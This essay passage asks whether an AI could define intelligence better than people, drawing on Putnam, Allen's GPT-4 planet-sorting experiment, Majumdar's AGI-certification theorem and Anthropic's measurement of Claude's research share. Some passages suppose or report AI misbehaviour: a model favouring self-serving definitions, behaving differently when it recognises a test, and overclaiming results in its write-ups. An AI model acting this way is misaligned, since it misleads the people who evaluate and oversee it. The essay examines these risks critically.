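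Irving's explanation looks the more promising for functional definitions, because these concern what machines can do. A machine that outdid everybody at everything would satisfy every functional definition that uses people as the standard. Its performance wouldn't settle whether it was conscious, or whether it was strong AI in Searle's sense. If Agüera y Arcas is right that many people now have consciousness in mind when they say "AGI", they could watch the machine do all this and still disagree about whether it was AGI.

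## Could an AI define intelligence better than people can?

People disagree about what counts as general intelligence. AI systems have solved mathematical problems that people could not, so perhaps one could also define intelligence better than any person has. Hardly anyone has argued for this directly, and most of the relevant evidence comes from work on other questions, such as how words get their meanings and how well language models judge their own results.

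The nearest thing to a direct attempt is a small experiment in *What is superintelligence?* (Cowen, 2025), in which the economist Tyler Cowen put the title question to o3 pro, then a leading OpenAI model. It described an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in virtually every domain, including scientific creativity, social skills and general wisdom. Cowen didn't think this was a superintelligent answer. When asked to compare its answer with Cowen's own, the model called the two a toss-up, praising his for "pithiness and viewpoint" and its own for "breadth and rigor".

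The model's answer also repeated a well-known human definition. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, and the model gave the same three examples. One answer from a 2025 model is weak evidence of what later systems could do, but anyone who asks an LLM what a word means risks getting a summary of what people have already written.

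### What a machine could add

When people define intelligence, they are judging themselves. O'Reilly's *The Problem with Intelligence* says that humans are intelligent because "we get to define" the word, and that control over the definition has always brought cultural and political power. Dolphins, for example, score lower because they have no hands and can't pick up a pen. Cycleback, in *Examining the Intelligence in Artificial Intelligence*, calls it shortsighted to define AI by human intelligence, since bats map space by echolocation and termites build elaborate homes without a single mind directing them.

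A machine might notice such assumptions more easily than people do. But Cycleback also argues that humans can't know which way of thinking is best for examining reality, and there is no obvious reason this limitation would apply only to humans. A machine would also be judging itself, and it might overrate whatever it did well. Its view would still be useful if its biases differed from ours, because each side could point out what the other had taken for granted.

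The second advantage is scale. An AI could test thousands of agents with different designs on thousands of tasks, and check which definition of intelligence best predicted how an agent would do on a new task. It could apply every definition in Legg and Hutter's collection to every agent, whereas people have to simplify. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of researchers, started from that collection but asked participants about a much shorter set of criteria.

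A machine can also read more than a person can. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that the science of mental testing already has a definition of general intelligence, and that AI researchers have debated the subject largely without referring to it. A model trained on both literatures could point out connections that specialists in either field had missed.

Even a model that shares human prejudices can help reveal them. Rudolph, Shech and Tamir (2024), in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, suggest using LLMs to expose bias in the prototypes that people associate with a concept, since the models reflect the biases in human language. A researcher could ask a model to invent a thousand intelligent characters and count how many were human, adult and talkative. The result would show what assumptions about intelligence the training text contains, and the researcher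 could decide whether any of them belong in a definition.

### Gold, jade and planets

Most people who own a gold ring couldn't tell it from a good imitation. They can still talk about gold because they rely on assayers and chemists who can tell the difference. The philosopher Hilary Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour in a 1975 paper, *The Meaning of "Meaning"*. On his account, "gold" refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as the ordinary samples people call gold. Chemists eventually found that nature, which is having 79 protons in each atomic nucleus. If Archimedes accepted as gold a piece of metal that a modern chemist would reject, he was mistaken, even if no test available to him could have shown it.

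Deferring to the chemist is sensible because the samples have a common nature, and a person buying gold wants the metal that has it. People can also recognise a good assayer without knowing any chemistry, because a dealer who relies on a bad one will keep buying fool's gold and go out of business.

Philosophers call gold a natural kind, meaning a category that exists whether or not anyone is interested in it. If intelligence is also a natural kind, an AI could discover what it consists of, as chemists did for gold. It might find that everything able to cope with unfamiliar problems shares a certain form of processing, perhaps the "richness" that Block thought his look-up machine lacked but couldn't describe. People would then have good reason to accept the discovery, even if it meant that some systems they had thought clever were not intelligent. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, on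 the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that a label for a mental difference is useful before science fully understands that difference. The history of "gold" supports this, since people traded the metal for thousands of years before anyone knew about protons.

But a useful label may cover things with different underlying natures. Putnam's example is jade, a word for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that look alike but differ in chemical composition. Intelligence could be similar, with quick learning, broad knowledge and good planning each depending on something different. These abilities tend to go together in people, but perhaps not in machines. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that an AI's odd errors don't by themselves show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that an excellent result on an IQ test doesn't justify assuming broad abilities. If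 machines can easily have some of these abilities without the others, an AI scientist might find that the word "intelligence" covers several natural kinds. It could describe each accurately, but somebody would still have to decide which to call intelligence.

Scientists sometimes have to make this kind of decision. The International Astronomical Union's draft definition of 16 August 2006 counted any round body orbiting a star as a planet, unless it was itself a star or a planet's satellite. Pluto would have qualified. The version of 24 August also required a planet to have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit, which excluded Pluto, although nobody had learned anything important about Pluto in those eight days.

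Most people accepted the ruling, presumably because astronomers use the word "planet" more than anyone else. No single profession has the most use for "intelligence". Schools, employers and regulators use the word for different purposes. If intelligence is an essentially contested concept, they could keep disagreeing about it even after scientists had a complete theory of minds. An AI might work out the consequences of each definition better than any person, but its preference among them would be one more opinion.

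### Which machine should people trust?

Suppose two AI systems propose incompatible definitions of intelligence. To side with the more intelligent system, people would first need a standard of intelligence to identify it, and that standard is what they were asking the systems for.

The gold example suggests a partial way out of this circle. People identified reliable assayers by their record long before anyone knew gold's atomic structure. They could likewise prefer the system whose definition of intelligence best predicted, for example, which agents would learn an unfamiliar job quickly. They wouldn't need their own definition to do this, but they would need to decide that learning unfamiliar jobs was the thing to predict. A different definition might better predict which agents would make original discoveries, and people couldn't tell from either record which prediction mattered more.

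Another worry is that an LLM's concepts, which come from human text, may be less stable than those of the people who wrote it. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, used several tasks to estimate how people and models organise concepts. People's answers gave much the same structure across languages, cultures and tasks, while the structure from a single model varied much more with the task. If a model's concept of intelligence changed with the form of the question, the model would be a poor authority on what the word means. The finding may not hold for current models, but the test is worth repeating on them.

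A machine that formed its own concepts would bring the opposite problem. Wolfram points out that human language has no descriptions for much of what exists, and that AI systems might in effect find descriptions that people have no way to state. A definition of intelligence based on these might sort minds very accurately, but people would have to trust each result because they couldn't check the reasoning behind it.

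An AI's definition might also be biased. A company that trains a model could teach it, deliberately or not, to describe intelligence in a way that suits the company's products. A system with goals of its own might prefer a definition that gave it more freedom or higher status. Training could also bias a model against itself, for example if its developers taught it to play down its abilities. Aguilera Briones recommends asking questions about any definition, such as who wrote it and who gains from it, and these apply to machines as well as to companies. He chose not to automate his own method for scoring definitions of AGI because, he argues, an automated scorer "would smuggle in the very value choices" that the method is supposed to expose.

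A biased author can still write a good definition if other people can see the argument for it and test its implications. An AI's possible bias is therefore a stronger reason not to accept its definition on authority than not to let it propose one.

### Who chooses the purpose?

Wolfram's views on goals suggest a different objection, which would apply even to a perfectly honest machine. He thinks machines will get very good at carrying out goals, but that there is no way to automate inventing them. People's goals come from their biology, psychology and cultural history. A box on a desk that thought as well as any brain would have no such history, so it would not have our purposes. Purposes also change in ways that are hard to foresee. Wolfram's example is walking on a treadmill for an hour, which would have sounded crazy to somebody a thousand years ago.

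A definition made for use needs a purpose, as Wang's "working definitions" do. A hospital might want to count a system as intelligent only if it notices its own mistakes, because an overconfident diagnosis can kill a patient. An economist forecasting unemployment might care only about how much paid work the system can do. An AI could write an excellent definition for either, but to write one for everybody, it would need to know whose purpose takes priority.

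Wolfram's claim about machines is probably too strong. A program can generate possible goals and pick one, and if goals come from a particular history, a machine that operated for many years might acquire some from its own. But the argument about definitions doesn't depend on his claim. If a machine did choose a purpose, people would still have to decide whether to share it. The choice of purpose matters less if intelligence is like gold, because most people who ask what gold is want the same thing from the answer.

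### GPT-4 as a sorter of planets

Philosophers call the work of designing, assessing and improving concepts "conceptual engineering". In *Conceptual engineering using large language models*, Allen tried using an LLM for part of this work. The idea goes back to Rudolf Carnap, who in 1955 imagined giving a robot a definition and a description of an individual, then asking it whether the individual fits the definition.

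In October 2023 Allen had GPT-4 do the robot's job. He used three definitions of "planet", from the *Oxford English Dictionary* and the two 2006 texts, and three of "woman", from the same dictionary, the philosopher Sally Haslanger and a vocabulary of LGBTQ+ terms. For each concept he took 100 cases from the public database Wikidata, which classed half of them as examples of the concept and half as something else. Each time, GPT-4 received a definition and a short description of one case, wrote an argument, and answered "positive" or "negative".

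GPT-4 agreed with Wikidata on 96 to 98 of the 100 cases, whichever definition it used. Its scores on Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.92 to 0.96, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It rejected one object that Wikidata listed as a planet, because the object's description called it a brown dwarf. Allen considers the Wikidata listing a likely mistake.

The high scores are less reassuring than they look, because GPT-4 seems to have relied largely on the ordinary idea of a planet instead of the definition it was given. The definition of 24 August requires a planet to orbit the Sun, and only eight known bodies meet it. Most of Wikidata's 50 planets should therefore have failed, but GPT-4 rejected only the brown dwarf. This is a serious fault in a robot meant to show what a definition implies, although it may be what most readers would want, since the reference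 to the Sun is widely seen as a flaw in the definition.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whether a model could write a better definition, because people had written all six. The scores didn't help to choose among them either. Haslanger defines "woman" partly by social subordination, with the aim of opposing injustice, while the dictionary's definition is "an adult female human being". GPT-4 agreed with Wikidata on 97 cases under Haslanger's definition and 96 under the dictionary's, so anyone choosing between the two would have to consider what each is for.

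In the short follow-up *Carnap's Robot Redux*, Allen accepts that the method depends on trusting the model to capture what a concept means. He also suggests getting people to adopt a redesigned concept by changing the facts in online databases to fit it, since search engines and recommendation systems draw on those databases. An AI's definition of intelligence could spread the same way. Many people might start using it without ever hearing an argument for it, which would be a poor way to settle the meaning of a disputed word.

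### Can an AI certify that it is generally intelligent?

An AI might write a good definition of intelligence and still be unable to tell whether it met that definition. Majumdar holds that a system can be general only relative to stated tasks and resources, and he argues that certification is impossible even when these are stated. According to his theorem, no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every agent, whether it is an AGI. An agent's own internal procedures are also computable, so he concludes that an AGI can't certify itself and that self-improvement plans that rely on such certificates are "ill-posed".

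The proof uses Rice's theorem, a result from 1953 about what one program can find out about another. It covers every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, and it shows that no program can detect such a property correctly in all cases. An example shows why:

1. Suppose that somebody has a perfect AGI certifier.
2. Take a program that is an AGI, and add a first step that makes it run some other program, X, to the end before it does anything else.
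3. If X eventually stops, the combined program goes on to behave as an AGI. If X runs for ever, the combined program never does anything.
4. The certifier's verdict on the combined program would therefore reveal whether X stops. This would work for any X, but Turing proved that no program can answer that question in every case.

But Majumdar's agents have a fixed budget of time and computation, and Rice's theorem is about programs with no such limit. An examiner can run the combined program until its time is up. If X is still running then, the agent has failed the task, even if X would have stopped later. When the list of tasks is finite and the budget is fixed, a certifier can run the agent on every task, allow for every outcome of its random choices, and add up the results. This might take longer than the age of the universe, but it would always finish with the right answer. Majumdar's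 theorem is therefore false for such cases.

The theorem might hold if there were infinitely many tasks and longer tasks came with larger budgets. Even then, it would matter little for a definition that required success on a certain share of tasks. The tasks' weights add up to 1, so some finite set of tasks has 99.9% of the weight. A certifier that can run and score those tasks can classify every agent except those scoring within 0.1 percentage points of the pass mark.

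Majumdar's conclusion about self-certification has another flaw. A sound and complete certifier has to be right about every possible agent, but an agent certifying itself has to be right only about itself. A certifier allowed to answer "don't know" could be right whenever it gave a verdict. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine works on the same principle, since it leaves its code unchanged when it has no proof.

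The argument doesn't favour human examiners over machines. A committee that follows a fixed checklist is carrying out a computable procedure, so any limit on such procedures applies to the committee too. The argument is also about certifying AGI, not defining it. Majumdar defines AGI in the same paper where he argues that nobody can certify it. Similarly, "a program that eventually stops" is a clear definition, although no method can always tell whether a program fits it.

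In practice, examiners can use statistics instead of proof. An agent that failed 1% of tasks would have only about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tasks in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), so an examiner who sees an agent pass all 300 can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. This holds only if the tasks are a random sample of the work that matters and the agent doesn't behave differently because it recognises a test. No number of successes can prove that the agent never fails, but a definition that tolerates some failures doesn't require that proof.

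Majumdar has another theorem that seems to rule this out. He says that however many tasks are tested, the results can't reliably distinguish some mix of tasks on which the agent is an AGI from another on which it isn't. If the definition tolerates 5% failures, the second mix gives a failed task more than 5% of the weight, as in his argument that generality is fragile. The chance that 300 random tasks would all miss that task is less than one in four million, so the results would almost certainly reveal the difference. The theorem is right about agents very close to the limit, since 300 tasks can't separate a failure rate of 5% from one of 5.01%.

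### Models that grade their own work

Companies have started to use AI systems to judge what AI systems do. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed several measures that would help the public follow what happens inside AI companies, including the share of AI research done by AI. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured that share for its own model, Claude. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then studied how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and separate Claude graders rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

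By these ratings, Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and did none of it with full autonomy. Claude could therefore be said to do none, a quarter or nearly all of Anthropic's research, depending on the level chosen. The levels came from Epoch AI, so Claude, like GPT-4 in Allen's experiment, was applying a definition that people had written.

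Using separate graders protects against some mistakes, but not against one that all copies of Claude share, such as too generous an idea of what it means to lead a project. If the graders applied the same standard to both months, such a bias would raise the 26% but couldn't by itself explain the growth since February. People outside Anthropic could check for the bias by rating a sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Anthropic says it plans to embed independent evaluators who will monitor such measurements.

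There is direct evidence that models overrate their own research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but the best of them achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement. In their write-ups, the models claimed more than their results supported.

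*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) found a related weakness. AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the research questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. One recurring fault was that the agents misjudged how good research has to be to be worth publishing.

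In one study, people could see that the models were wrong by comparing their work with the measured gain from the human method. In the other, they could compare it with the judgement of researchers who had worked on the same question. It would be harder to catch a model that overrated its own definition of intelligence. People could test the definition by how well it predicts what agents do, but they would first have to agree on what it should predict.
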